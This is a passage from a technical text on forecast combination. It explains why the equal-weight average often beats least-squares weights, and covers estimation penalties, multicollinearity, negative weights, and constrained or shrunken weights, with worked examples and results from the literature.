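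Trenkler and Liski (1986), in a note that shares Clemen's title, proposed using an F-test to decide whether to impose the restrictions. The test compares the increase in squared error from the restrictions with the increase expected from noise. For the hog prices, dropping the intercept and making the weights sum to one raises the in-sample SSE from 158.9 to 171.5. The increase is 6.3 per restriction and the estimated noise variance is 158.9/13 = 12.2, so the F-statistic is 0.5. It would have to exceed 3.8 to reject the restrictions at the 5% level. A forecaster who followed the test would have kept the sum-to-one weights and done slightly worse in 1980 and 1981, though not by enough to discredit the test.

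### Correcting the bias alone

Bias correction helps only if the past bias is real and continues, though it seems the safest of these adjustments because it requires only one coefficient for the equal-weight average. Clemen and Winkler calculated 32 average errors for the individual GNP forecasts, and none was significantly different from zero at the 5% level. When they corrected the forecasts for these errors anyway, the combinations did slightly worse. In his 1989 review, Clemen describes Figlewski's study of inflation forecasts, where the results seemed to favour a correction. Figlewski argued against it on the grounds of rational expectations, the theory that forecasters use the available information and so do not keep repeating an error they could detect.

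Correcting a small bias can make forecasts less accurate on new data, as the airline forecasts for 1953 illustrate. The equal-weight average was too high by 3.46 on average. Subtracting this from every forecast lowers the in-sample MSE by 3.46², from 150 to 138. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates each month's correction from the other eleven months, which makes every error 12/11 times as large as its in-sample corrected value. The MSE is then 138 × (12/11)², or about 164, compared with 150 for the uncorrected average. With the same scatter around the mean, the correction would lower the leave-one-out MSE only if the average error exceeded about 5.1.

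## Estimation error: why the equal-weight average often beats fitted weights

In Clemen and Winkler's GNP results, the equal-weight average beat weights fitted to sum to one in seven of eight series. Economists keep finding this pattern, which Stock and Watson (2004) named the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, and made a separate forecast from each predictor. These forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average did worse than a benchmark that predicts growth from its own past. Combinations of them often beat the benchmark, and the most successful combinations, such as the equal-weight average, were the least sensitive to each forecast's recent performance.

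The puzzle, in a phrase Liu and Vasnev quote, is that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". "Simple" again means the equal-weight average and its relatives, and least squares is one of the adaptive methods.

The optimal weights, if known, would do at least as well on average as equal weights. But a finite record never gives them exactly, so fitted weights can do worse than equal weights. This happens when the estimation error reduces accuracy by more than the optimal weights would have improved it.

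### What it costs to fit the weights

The cost has a simple formula for weights that sum to one. Assume the best case for least squares, in which the forecasts are unbiased, their errors are independent from one period to the next, and the covariance matrix of the errors never changes. Write **x**ₜ for the m − 1 differences between the other forecasts and the base forecast. The regression is then

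$$y_t - f_{mt} = \mathbf{x}_t'\mathbf{w}^* + \varepsilon_t$$

Here **w**\* is the vector of optimal weights on the other forecasts, and εₜ is the error of the optimal combination, with variance V\*. This error is uncorrelated with the differences in **x**ₜ because it has the same covariance with the error of every component forecast.

The fitted weights miss **w**\* by a random amount, which adds a second error to the forecast for a new period. The expected squared error becomes

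$$V_{\text{fit}} = V^* + V^*\,E\big[\mathbf{x}'(X'X)^{-1}\mathbf{x}\big]$$

where X is the table of past differences and **x** holds the new ones. The quantity in brackets is the leverage the new period would have. Leverages within the training record add up to m − 1, so they average (m − 1)/T, and on a long record a new period's expected leverage is close to that average. This gives the rule that Elliott and Liao use:

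$$V_{\text{fit}} \approx V^*\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{T}\right)$$

The rule slightly understates the penalty on short records. With normally distributed errors, the exact penalty is (m − 1)/(T − m). For two forecasts and eleven months that is 11%, compared with 9% from the rule. In the airline example, each leave-one-out fit used eleven months, and the MSE was 13% higher than with equal weights. Each extra coefficient adds about 1/T to the penalty, so the full regression with an intercept and free weights has a penalty of about (m + 1)/T relative to its own best possible fit.

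Suppose the equal-weight average has an expected squared error of V\*(1 + g), where g is the relative gain from knowing the optimal weights. Fitting the weights lowers the expected error only if g exceeds (m − 1)/T, so the record must be longer than (m − 1)/g periods. The table gives this break-even length.

| Number of forecasts | Gain of 10% | Gain of 5% | Gain of 2% | Gain of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
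| 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| 7 | 60 | 120 | 300 | 600 |
| 10 | 90 | 180 | 450 | 900 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 950 | 1,900 |

With seven quarterly forecasts, fitting weights for a 5% gain is justified only after 30 years of data, and for a 2% gain only after 75. Stock and Watson had at most 73 forecasts for any country. Fitting a separate weight to each of those 73 would carry a penalty of 44%, even using all 164 quarters of their data.

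A forecaster does not know g, and the in-sample gap overstates it. The in-sample MSE of the fitted combination averages V\*(1 − (m − 1)/T), so the equal-weight average looks worse by about g + (m − 1)/T. Fitting therefore looks worthwhile only if the in-sample gap is more than twice (m − 1)/T. For the airline forecasts, the gap was under 0.1%, below the threshold of 17%. For the hog prices, it was 11%, just below the threshold of 12.5%, though the fitted weights did slightly better in the test.

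Even the exact formula does not explain all the losses in the GNP study. With four forecasts and 20 quarters, it gives a penalty of 3/16, or 19%. The sum-to-one weights did worse than the equal-weight average by more than that in five of the eight series, and by 60% in one. Chance may explain some of this, since each test had only about 25 quarters. But errors in forecasts several quarters ahead also persist, which violates the best-case assumptions, and the best weights may have changed over time, which would violate them too. Stock and Watson also found their results hard to explain in a stationary setting, where the statistical relationships stay the same.

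### Why the available gain is usually small

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if g is small, and Elliott and Liao set out to measure g. They divide each forecast error into an unforecastable shock shared by all forecasters and private noise that differs between them. Weights that sum to one can reduce only the private noise, but the estimation penalty applies to the whole of V\*, including the shared shock.

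For example, suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated private noise with variances of 1 and 3. Equal weights leave a noise variance of 1, while the optimal weights leave 0.75. Without a shared shock, the MSE is therefore 33% higher with equal weights than with optimal weights. A shared shock with a variance of 9 raises the two MSEs to 10 and 9.75, so the difference falls to 2.6% and the break-even record length rises to 39 periods.

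Elliott and Liao compared the two methods on forecasts of real US GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 1968 to 2019. They used every group of three forecasters who had all forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 triplets. The fitted weights necessarily beat the equal-weight average in-sample, but the average did better out-of-sample in about half the triplets. An earlier version, by Elliott alone, used 9,015 triplets with as few as 15 shared quarters, and the average did better out-of-sample in more than half of them. The shorter records may explain the difference. The triplets are far from independent, because the same forecasters appear in many of them.

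Elliott and Liao separated the private noise from the shared shock by estimating what a perfect forecaster would have predicted, using a simple model that predicts GDP from its previous value. By this estimate, the noise of every pair of forecasters was positively correlated, usually strongly, and most pairs had similar variances. But the model's errors enter every forecaster's measured noise, so they tend to make the noise look more correlated than it is.

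Based on these findings, Elliott and Liao assumed that the private noise has the same variance for every forecaster, that its correlations across forecasters are never negative, and that the optimal weights are never negative. They then drew random correlation matrices under these assumptions, setting the variance of the shared shock equal to that of the private noise. The great majority of gains from optimal weights were below 5%. With seven forecasts, nearly all were smaller than the 6% penalty for a record of 100 periods, and about 90% were smaller than the 3% penalty for 200 periods.

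Assuming equal variances rules out large differences in skill, which are one of the main reasons to fit weights. Later simulations in the same paper show that the assumption about negative weights also matters a great deal.

### The worst case for the average

Even under these assumptions, the equal-weight average can do badly when many forecasts are nearly the same. Elliott and Liao proved that in the worst case, one group of m₁ forecasts has uncorrelated noise and the rest are near-copies of each other. Each near-copy has a correlation of 1/m₁ with every member of the first group. The optimal combination is then a plain average of the first group, with no weight on the near-copies.

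The smallest example has three forecasts, A, B and C, each with a noise variance of 1. The noise in A and B is uncorrelated, while the noise in C has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Averaging A and B leaves a noise variance of 0.5, while averaging all three leaves 5/9, or about 0.56. Giving C any weight only adds noise, because the covariance of its noise with the average of A and B is 0.5, the same as that average's variance. A single forecast like C does little harm, but with equal weights, five near-copies in a group of seven would get five sevenths of the total weight.

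This result suggests *subset averaging*, in which the forecaster calculates the equal-weight average of every possible subset of the forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest MSE on the training record. This method still has estimation error, because a subset can have the lowest MSE by chance. But it has less freedom to fit noise than least squares does, because the weights within each subset are equal. The number of subsets grows quickly, from 127 for seven forecasts to more than a million for twenty.

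Elliott and Liao compared the methods in simulations with a training record of 100 periods. When shared and private noise were equally variable, the penalty was 3% for four forecasts and 6% for seven, calculated from the published MSEs.

| Structure of the private noise | Forecasts | Gain from optimal weights | MSE, optimal weights | MSE, fitted weights | MSE, equal weights | MSE, best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
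| Worst case, 6 distinct forecasts | 7 | 1.5% | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| Worst case, 4 distinct forecasts | 7 | 10.1% | 1.250 | 1.330 | 1.375 | 1.302 |
| Worst case, 2 distinct forecasts | 7 | 14.3% | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |
| Random, no negative optimal weights | 4 | 1.5% | 1.512 | 1.559 | 1.534 | 1.553 |
| Random, no negative optimal weights | 7 | 1.6% | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
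| Random, negative weights allowed | 4 | 7.1% | 1.474 | 1.520 | 1.578 | 1.561 |
| Random, negative weights allowed | 7 | 11.9% | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

In every row, the (m − 1)/T rule correctly predicts whether fitted or equal weights do better. Subset averaging is the best practical method when several forecasts are near-copies of each other. When the optimal weights can be negative, least squares clearly beats it, because no average of a subset can subtract one forecast from another. The case for equal weights therefore depends heavily on negative optimal weights being rare in practice, and positive correlations alone do not rule them out.

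Adding more forecasts raises the penalty and can also reduce the gain. Elliott and Liao showed that the private noise of both the equal-weight average and the optimal combination shrinks towards zero as m grows, if the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix stays bounded. This eigenvalue is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the noise can have when the squared weights add up to one. It stays bounded if, for example, each forecaster's noise is correlated only with that of two neighbours. In the limit, both combinations are left with only the shared shock, so fitting weights gains nothing. Elliott and Liao see this as support for the simple averages used by Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts.

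The bound fails if a fixed fraction of the forecasters are near-copies, however many forecasters there are. If the shock common to the copies is as variable as the private noise, the gain approaches the square of that fraction. The gain is about 4% when a fifth of the forecasts are copies and about 60% when four fifths are. Even the larger gain would not justify fitting 200 weights on 100 periods, but removing the duplicates would capture most of it.

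### How the explanations fit together

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to estimation error in the weights. They supported this with simulations and a new look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. Their argument is easiest to follow with two forecasts. If w is the weight on the first forecast and D is the variance of the difference between the two, the expected squared error is

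$$V(w) = V^* + (w - w^*)^2 D$$

Smith and Wallis considered the case where the optimal weight w\* is one half. The equal-weight average then has no loss, and any fitted weight ŵ has an expected loss of (ŵ − ½)²D, so a weight of 0.7 would lose 0.04D. They found that this effect was not large but explained the puzzle, and concluded that the average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example had no practical importance.

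Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, extended the argument to any optimal weight. The textbook formula for the variance of a combination treats the weights as fixed numbers, but fitted weights are random. If they are independent of the new forecasts, their randomness adds var(ŵ) × D to the variance. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) uses the same term to explain why fitted weights so often do worse than the equal-weight average.

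For two forecasts, this is the same penalty as before. The variance of the fitted weight is about V\*/(TD), so multiplying by D gives V\*/T. When two forecasts are very similar, D is small and the weight is hard to estimate, but an error in the weight also has less effect on the combined forecast.

Using equal weights raises the expected squared error by (½ − w\*)²D above its minimum, while using a fitted weight raises it by the variance of that weight times D. The equal-weight average therefore does better on average when the optimal weight, w\*, is within one standard error of one half. For the airline forecasts, the fitted weight was 0.475 with a standard error of about 0.29, so there was no reason in the data to prefer it to one half.

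Claeskens and colleagues tested their theory on simulated series with 30 past values, combining a forecast based on the latest value with one based on the value before it. The table shows the variance of the combined forecast's error for four kinds of series. The first column is the ratio of the two forecasts' error variances, larger to smaller, calculated from the simulation settings.

| Ratio of error variances | Equal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Fitted optimal weights |
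|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.1 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 1.6 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 2.3 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, fitting the optimal weight raised the combined forecast's error variance by 3.5% relative to equal weights, close to the 1/30 given by the rule. When one forecast had 2.3 times the error variance of the other, fitting reduced the combined variance by 16%. Inverse-MSE weights were almost as good as the better of the other two methods in every row, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the covariances. Claeskens and colleagues also showed that random weights can bias the combination even if every forecast is unbiased, but this bias was negligible in their simulations.

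Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, looked at why studies so rarely detect an advantage for fitted weights. They simulated two forecasts whose optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75, then fitted the weights on half of each record and tested them on the other half. On records shorter than 1,000 periods, the standard test detected that the equal-weight average was worse less than half the time. So when fitted weights fail to beat equal weights in a test, that is weak evidence that equal weights are optimal.

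They traced the problem to the usual practice of fitting the component models first and the weights afterwards. In this two-step procedure, the random variation in measured accuracy comes mainly from the component models, and the estimated weights add almost nothing to it. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) reports the same result. The formula for V(w) reconciles this result with Smith and Wallis. The error in a fitted weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and its effect on the MSE depends on the square of that error, so the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Estimation error can therefore be large enough to put the average ahead but much too small for a test to detect.

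The papers differ mainly over the remedy. Smith and Wallis recommend simpler weights, while Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the component models and the weights together in one step. They tested this on two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, fitted on 1990 to 2004 and tested on 2005 to 2019. The forecasts were whole probability distributions, scored by the probability density they gave to the actual returns. Fitting only the weights brought no detectable improvement over equal weights, but fitting the models and weights together clearly beat both.

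One-step fitting requires access to the component models, which nobody combining survey forecasts has. If the models are linear regressions, fitting them together is a single regression on all their predictors. That pools the underlying information, as in Granger's example, instead of combining forecasts that are already fixed. The proof that one-step fitting does better applies only as the record grows without limit. With 40 quarters of data, a joint fit could do worse than the average for the same reason that fitted weights do.

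### Evidence from the euro area

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested whether other ways of combining the forecasts in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters could beat the equal-weight average. They tried least-squares weights, weights based on past performance, trimmed means (which drop the most extreme forecasts), principal components and Bayesian shrinkage. Few methods beat the average out of sample for GDP growth and unemployment, but more did for inflation.

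With so many methods in the comparison, some would probably beat the average by luck. Genre and colleagues allowed for this with White's reality check, which tests whether the best of many methods outperforms what chance alone would produce. Based on the results, they cautioned against assuming that any of the improvements would last, including those for inflation.

*Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* reaches a more favorable conclusion about fitted weights, using GDP and inflation forecasts from the same survey. Its fitted weights performed well out-of-sample even with many forecasts, but only when they were constrained to be positive and sum to one. This constraint is a form of shrinkage that greatly limits how closely the weights can fit the noise in a short record. The result is compatible with the puzzle because it is not evidence for unrestricted least squares.

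### When equal weights are a poor choice

The equal-weight average depends on bad forecasts having already been removed. Elliott suggests that this happens naturally in the US survey, because poor forecasters tend to drop out. A collection of untested models has not been screened in this way. Hendry and Clements point out that when the weights are fixed in advance, including a forecast that adds no information to the others can make the combination less accurate. Fitting the weights can at least move that forecast's weight towards zero.

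Suppose ten forecasts share a shock with a variance of 1 and have uncorrelated private noise. Five are good, with a noise variance of 1, and five are poor, with a noise variance of 9. The equal-weight average has an MSE of 1.50, which is 27% higher than the 1.18 achieved by the optimal weights. With 50 periods of training data, weights fitted by least squares have an expected MSE of about 1.45, slightly better than the equal-weight average.

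Averaging only the five good forecasts gives 1.20. The difference in skill is so large that 50 periods of data would almost certainly be enough to identify those five, and least squares would need more than 500 periods to do better than their average. Dropping the poor forecasts captures nearly all of the gain and adds very little estimation error.

A long record makes least squares much more attractive. Fitting weights for seven river-flow models to ten years of daily data would carry a best-case penalty of only 6/3,650, or 0.16%. River-flow errors often persist from day to day, so the true penalty would be higher, but even a penalty many times larger could be small next to the gain from giving less weight to a poor model.

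## Multicollinearity: when the forecasts resemble one another

*Multicollinearity* occurs when one component forecast is nearly a linear combination of the others, for example because two agencies run almost the same model. It affects the least-squares combination, whose fitted weights can become very unstable, but not the equal-weight average. Even so, the penalty for fitting weights depends on the number of forecasts and the length of the record, not on how similar the forecasts are.

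### Correlated forecasts and correlated errors

Good forecasts of the same quantity are correlated because they all follow the outcome. The retailer's forecasts A and B have a correlation of 0.98, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.2. The correlation between the errors determines how much noise an average can cancel, while the correlation between the forecasts affects how precisely a regression with free weights can estimate each weight.

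In practice the errors are usually correlated too. Soule (2019), in *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations*, examined 78 sets of quarterly economic forecasts from 15 countries. The median correlation between two experts' errors was often above 0.7, and in at least 85% of the sets even the least correlated pair had a correlation above 0.3.

Correlated errors limit what any combination can achieve. If m forecasts have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the equal-weight average is optimal and has an error variance of

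$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.7, two forecasts reduce the variance to 0.85σ² and ten reduce it to 0.73σ², but no number of forecasts can bring it below 0.7σ². Soule credits Clemen and Winkler with the equivalent result that such a group is never worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, or about 1.4 here. Clemen and Winkler also found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly when sources are dependent.

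Ignoring the correlation also makes the combined forecast look more precise than it is. For the ten forecasts above, assuming independence gives a variance of 0.1σ² instead of 0.73σ², so the typical error is 2.7 times as large as expected. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* warns that confidence bands calculated this way can be much too narrow.

### Eigenvalues, condition numbers and variance inflation

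Least squares finds the weights by inverting a matrix built from the forecasts. To see what near-dependence does to it, subtract each forecast's average and divide by its standard deviation. For two forecasts with correlation r, the matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the sum and the difference of the two standardized forecasts are each divided by √2, their variances are the *eigenvalues* of this matrix, 1 + r and 1 − r. For the retailer's forecasts these are 1.98 and 0.019, so almost all the variation is in the sum. Inverting the matrix turns the eigenvalues into their reciprocals, 0.5 and 51, so any noise in the record that happens to correlate with the difference is greatly magnified in the weights.

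There are as many eigenvalues as forecasts. An eigenvalue near zero means that some weighted sum of the forecasts hardly varies. The weights in that sum, called an *eigenvector*, show which forecasts are involved.

The *condition number* is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It is 1 for uncorrelated standardized forecasts and 102 for the retailer's forecasts. It depends on how the forecaster prepares the data. If the forecaster didn't subtract the averages, it would be about 4,900, mainly because both forecasts are always close to 100.

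The *variance inflation factor* (VIF) measures the effect on each weight separately. To calculate it, regress forecast i on all the other forecasts and take R², the share of its variation that they explain:

$$\text{VIF}_i = \frac{1}{1-R_i^2}$$

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is the number by which the variance of the fitted weight is multiplied because forecast i is correlated with the others. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the VIF. For the retailer, R² is 0.98² and the VIF is 26, so the standard errors are about five times as large. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) point out in *Too similar to combine?* that the estimates of the two weights have a correlation of −r, so noise that raises one weight usually lowers the other.

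The common rule of thumb that a VIF above 10 is a warning makes little sense for forecasts, because more accurate forecasts have a higher VIF even when their errors are independent. Suppose two forecasts each equal the outcome plus independent noise of the same variance. If the variance of the outcome is 10 times that of the noise, the VIF is 5.8, and if it is 20 times, the VIF is 10.8.

The VIF is more useful for finding dependence that pairwise correlations miss. Suppose the forecasts being combined are A, B and a published consensus that is the average of the two. If A and B were uncorrelated and equally variable, each would correlate at only 0.71 with the consensus, yet all three VIFs would be infinite. Taking 0.1 off the weights of both A and B and adding 0.2 to the weight of the consensus leaves every combined forecast unchanged, so least squares cannot determine a unique set of weights.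 Peña and van den Dool (2008) make the same point about two identical climate models in *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*. Unconstrained regression cannot determine the two models' separate weights, however much data there is.

### Unstable weights and a stable forecast

The consensus example also shows that bad weights can still produce a good forecast, because two very different sets of weights can produce the same combined forecasts.

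For near-dependence, take two unbiased forecasts with the same error variance σ², error correlation ρ and weights that sum to one. The optimal weight is one half. With V\* = σ²(1 + ρ)/2 and D = 2σ²(1 − ρ), the earlier formula for the variance of the fitted weight gives

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w) \approx \frac{V^*}{TD} = \frac{1+\rho}{4T(1-\rho)}$$

With T = 40, the standard error of the fitted weight is √(1.5/80) = 0.14 when ρ = 0.5 and √(1.95/8) = 0.49 when ρ = 0.95. In the second case, a fitted weight anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5 would not be unusual, even though the true optimal weight is 0.5.

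The expected loss is V\*/T at every correlation, because D cancels as before. The table gives the figures for an error variance of 100.

| Error correlation | Standard error of the weight | Variance of the difference, D | MSE with optimal weights, V\* | Expected loss from fitting | Loss relative to V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 200 | 50.0 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 100 | 75.0 | 1.88 | 2.5% |
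| 0.8 | 0.24 | 40 | 90.0 | 2.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 10 | 97.5 | 2.44 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.12 | 2 | 99.5 | 2.49 | 2.5% |

When ρ = 0.5, the two forecasts typically differ by 10, so an error of 0.14 in the weight moves the combined forecast by 1.4. When ρ = 0.95, they typically differ by only 3.2, so an error of 0.49 moves it by 1.6. Collinearity therefore makes the weights hard to interpret long before it seriously harms the combined forecast, and a weight of 0.9 on one of two similar forecasts is no evidence that it is the better one.

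This qualifies some of the older literature, which often blames unstable weights for poor combinations. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, call instability an important factor in the poor record of weights that account for accuracy and dependence. They worked out the sampling distribution of the weights for two forecasts, then treated larger combinations as a sequence of two-forecast combinations. According to Soule's summary, they found that the weights are most sensitive when the forecasts are about equally accurate or the error correlation is close to 1, and that adding forecasts moves the sequence closer to these conditions. The formula above gives the same pattern: with 30 periods and an error correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the weight is 0.27 for equally accurate forecasts, but 0.12 if one has four times the error variance of the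 other.

Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, found the instability in simulations and in nominal GNP forecasts from four well-known forecasters. According to Soule, Kang refitted the weights each quarter on the previous 20 quarters, and one forecaster's weight could change by as much as 1.0 from one quarter to the next. The standard deviation of these changes was above 0.2 for all four.

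Sampling error alone could produce swings of about this size. If four equally accurate forecasts had error correlations of 0.9, weights estimated from 20 quarters would have a standard error of about 0.6. Consecutive fits share 19 of those quarters, so the weights would typically change by about 0.2 from one fit to the next. But the 19% penalty calculated earlier for four forecasts and 20 quarters would apply even if the errors were uncorrelated. Kang's recommendation to use the simple average is sensible with so few quarters, but the number of weights is a better reason for it than their instability.

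### When the forecast suffers too

The cancellation in the formula holds only if future differences between the forecasts resemble past ones. Suppose the error correlation is 0.95 during the 40 training periods and then falls to 0.5, perhaps because an unusual recession affects the two models differently. The fitted weight still has a standard error of 0.49, but the variance of the difference between the forecasts is now ten times as large. The expected loss therefore rises from 2.5% to 33% of the optimal MSE. The equal-weight average is optimal both before and after the change, so it incurs no loss. Soule cites a 2016 study by Blanc and Setzer, which similarly concluded that covariance-based weights are less robust to structural change when the correlation is higher.

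A problem with a single forecast can have the same effect. With weights of 1.49 and −0.49, each about two standard errors from one half, a faulty update that adds 10 to the first forecast raises the combined forecast by 14.9. It would raise the equal-weight average by 5. If the first forecast becomes unavailable, the second forecast's weight of −0.49 is useless on its own, and the forecaster has to refit.

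Revisions to the outcomes can also make the training record misleading, even when the weights are constrained. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* describes a test on day-ahead forecasts of electricity load in seven European zones, using weights that were never negative and summed to one. A combination trained on provisional load figures beat the published forecast in all seven zones when judged by those figures, but in only four when judged by the settled ones. The corrected forecasts had acquired a shared bias, which such weights cannot remove.

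Finally, the number of forecasts may be large relative to the length of the record. Peña and van den Dool had nine climate models and 21 years of forecasts. With independent years and normally distributed data, fitting nine free weights would raise the expected squared error by about 80%, whether or not the models were collinear. Their statement that collinearity gives an unstable solution "even with plentiful data" is true of the weights, but the more basic problem in their study was that they had too few years.

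### Why weights become negative

In terms of the error correlation, the condition for the less accurate of two forecasts to have a negative optimal weight is

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_{\text{smaller}}}{\sigma_{\text{larger}}}$$

Suppose the error standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, which makes the threshold 0.83, and the correlation is 0.9. The covariance is 1.08 and the variance of the difference is 1 + 1.44 − 2.16 = 0.28. The optimal weights are then

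$$w_1 = \frac{1.44-1.08}{0.28} = 1.29, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-1.08}{0.28} = -0.29$$

The least-squares combination has an error variance of 0.98, compared with 1.15 for equal weights. It gives the better forecast a weight of 1.29 and the worse one a weight of −0.29. If the better forecast is 104 and the worse one is 110, the combined forecast is 102.3, which is outside their range.

Most of the gain in this example comes from dropping the worse forecast, since the better one alone has an error variance of 1.00. The negative weight lowers the variance by only a further 0.02. With 40 periods, the weight's standard error is 0.30, so about one record in six would give it the wrong sign, and the fitted combination has an expected error variance of about 1.00, the same as the better forecast. A forecaster who knew which forecast was better would need 43 periods before fitting the weight did better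 than using that forecast alone.

Compared with the equal-weight average, however, fitting the weights becomes more attractive as the correlation rises if one of the two forecasts is clearly worse. Averaging two similar forecasts cancels little noise and still gives the worse one half the weight. Fitting breaks even with the average after about 6 periods when the correlation is 0.9, but after 22 when it is 0.5. According to Soule, Blanc and Setzer also found that the required sample shrinks as the correlation rises.

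In larger groups, many weights can be negative at once. Soule's formulas cover one skilled expert and a group of less accurate forecasters who are all equally accurate, with the same error correlation for every pair. If the expert has half the error variance of the others, the optimal weight on each of the others turns negative once the correlation passes 0.71, which real forecasts often reach. With nine others and a correlation of 0.8, the optimal weights are 1.34 on the expert and −0.04 on each of the rest.

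Fitted weights can also be negative by chance. When two forecasts are equally accurate, neither optimal weight is negative, but with an error correlation of 0.95 and 40 periods of data, one of the fitted weights would be negative in about three records out of ten. The fit is especially erratic when the forecasts are very similar. With a correlation of 0.99 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.05, the formula gives the first forecast a weight of 2.68. Swapping the two standard deviations changes it to −1.68.

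### The dispute over allowing them

Peña and van den Dool, who worked at US government forecasting centres, reject negative weights for three practical reasons. They argue that users will not believe a forecast of cold weather based on a model that predicts warmth, that negative weights cause problems when the weights must sum to one, and that it is hard to construct a probability distribution with them.

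The objection about credibility matters to a public agency, but it rests on a misunderstanding of what the negative weight does. In the example above, the combined forecast still rises when both forecasts rise together. The weights, 1.29 and −0.29, also still add up to one, although they cannot be read as shares or probabilities. The objection about distributions is much stronger. If the worse forecast has the wider distribution, subtracting 0.29 times that distribution leaves negative probabilities in the tails. A forecaster who needs only a single number does not face this problem.

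Radchenko and colleagues argue that setting every negative weight to zero is an arbitrary habit. In one of their simulations, with two forecasts and 30 periods, the optimal weight on one forecast was −0.29. Raising any fitted weight below −0.26 to that limit gave the best results, and raising negative weights to zero gave worse results than leaving them unchanged. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the ideal limit is the optimal weight itself. Because that weight is unknown in practice, they choose the limit by testing several values on later parts of the training record.

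They tested this on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, fitting on data from late 1999 and forecasting the 16 quarters from mid-2014. Without limits, the fitted weights for two-year GDP forecasts ranged from −30 to 25. The table shows the MSE relative to the equal-weight average, so values below 1 are improvements. All the weights sum to one. In the last row, the limit applies to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

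| Weights | Inflation, 1 year | GDP growth, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | GDP growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.96 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 3.81 | 5.34 | 4.63 |
| No negative weights | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Limit chosen from past data | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Limiting the weights matters more than allowing negative ones. Weights without limits did very badly for inflation and for most of the two-year forecasts, while non-negative weights beat the equal-weight average in every column. Relaxing the ban on negative weights helped substantially with unemployment but made almost no difference for inflation or one-year GDP growth. With only 16 test quarters and overlapping errors in the one- and two-year-ahead forecasts, even the unemployment result could depend heavily on one episode.

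Radchenko and colleagues also point out that one-year GDP growth fell outside the range of all the forecasts in 83% of quarters, so no combination with non-negative weights summing to one could have matched it in those quarters. This supports negative weights less than it seems to, because if every forecaster misses by the same amount, any weights that sum to one leave the miss unchanged. Negative weights help only if some forecasters predictably miss by more than others.

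When forecasters can predict how far each forecast will miss, correcting the forecasts works better than adjusting their weights. Suppose two forecasts have independent noise, each with a variance of 1, and current information indicates that the first is too low by 3 and the second by 1. Radchenko and colleagues' formula for this situation gives the first a weight of −1/6, even though the noise is uncorrelated, and the combination has an expected squared error of 1.83. Adding 3 to the first forecast and 1 to the second, then taking the equal-weight average, reduces that error to 0.5.

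## Constraints, ridge regression and shrinkage towards equal weights

When Radchenko and colleagues combined euro-area survey forecasts, limiting the fitted weights helped far more than allowing negative ones. Limits are one of several remedies that keep a separate weight for every forecast but make least squares less likely to fit noise. Others add a penalty that pulls the weights towards a target. All of them introduce some bias to reduce variance. A remedy is worth using only if it beats both the equal-weight average and the unrestricted least-squares combination.

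### Banning negative weights

Under the mildest constraint, the weights are chosen to minimise the usual sum of squared errors subject to wᵢ ≥ 0, and they can sum to any value. A stricter version also requires them to sum to one. Neither version has a general formula for the weights, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be zero, but standard optimisation software solves both quickly.

Suppose three unbiased forecasts, A, B and C, have error variances of 4, 6 and 9. The covariance is 2 between A and B, 5 between A and C, and 3 between B and C. With these values known, the weights and MSEs are:

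| Combination | A | B | C | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Sum to one, negative weights allowed | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| The same, with C set to zero and the others rescaled | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.38 |
| Non-negative and sum to one | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 3.33 |

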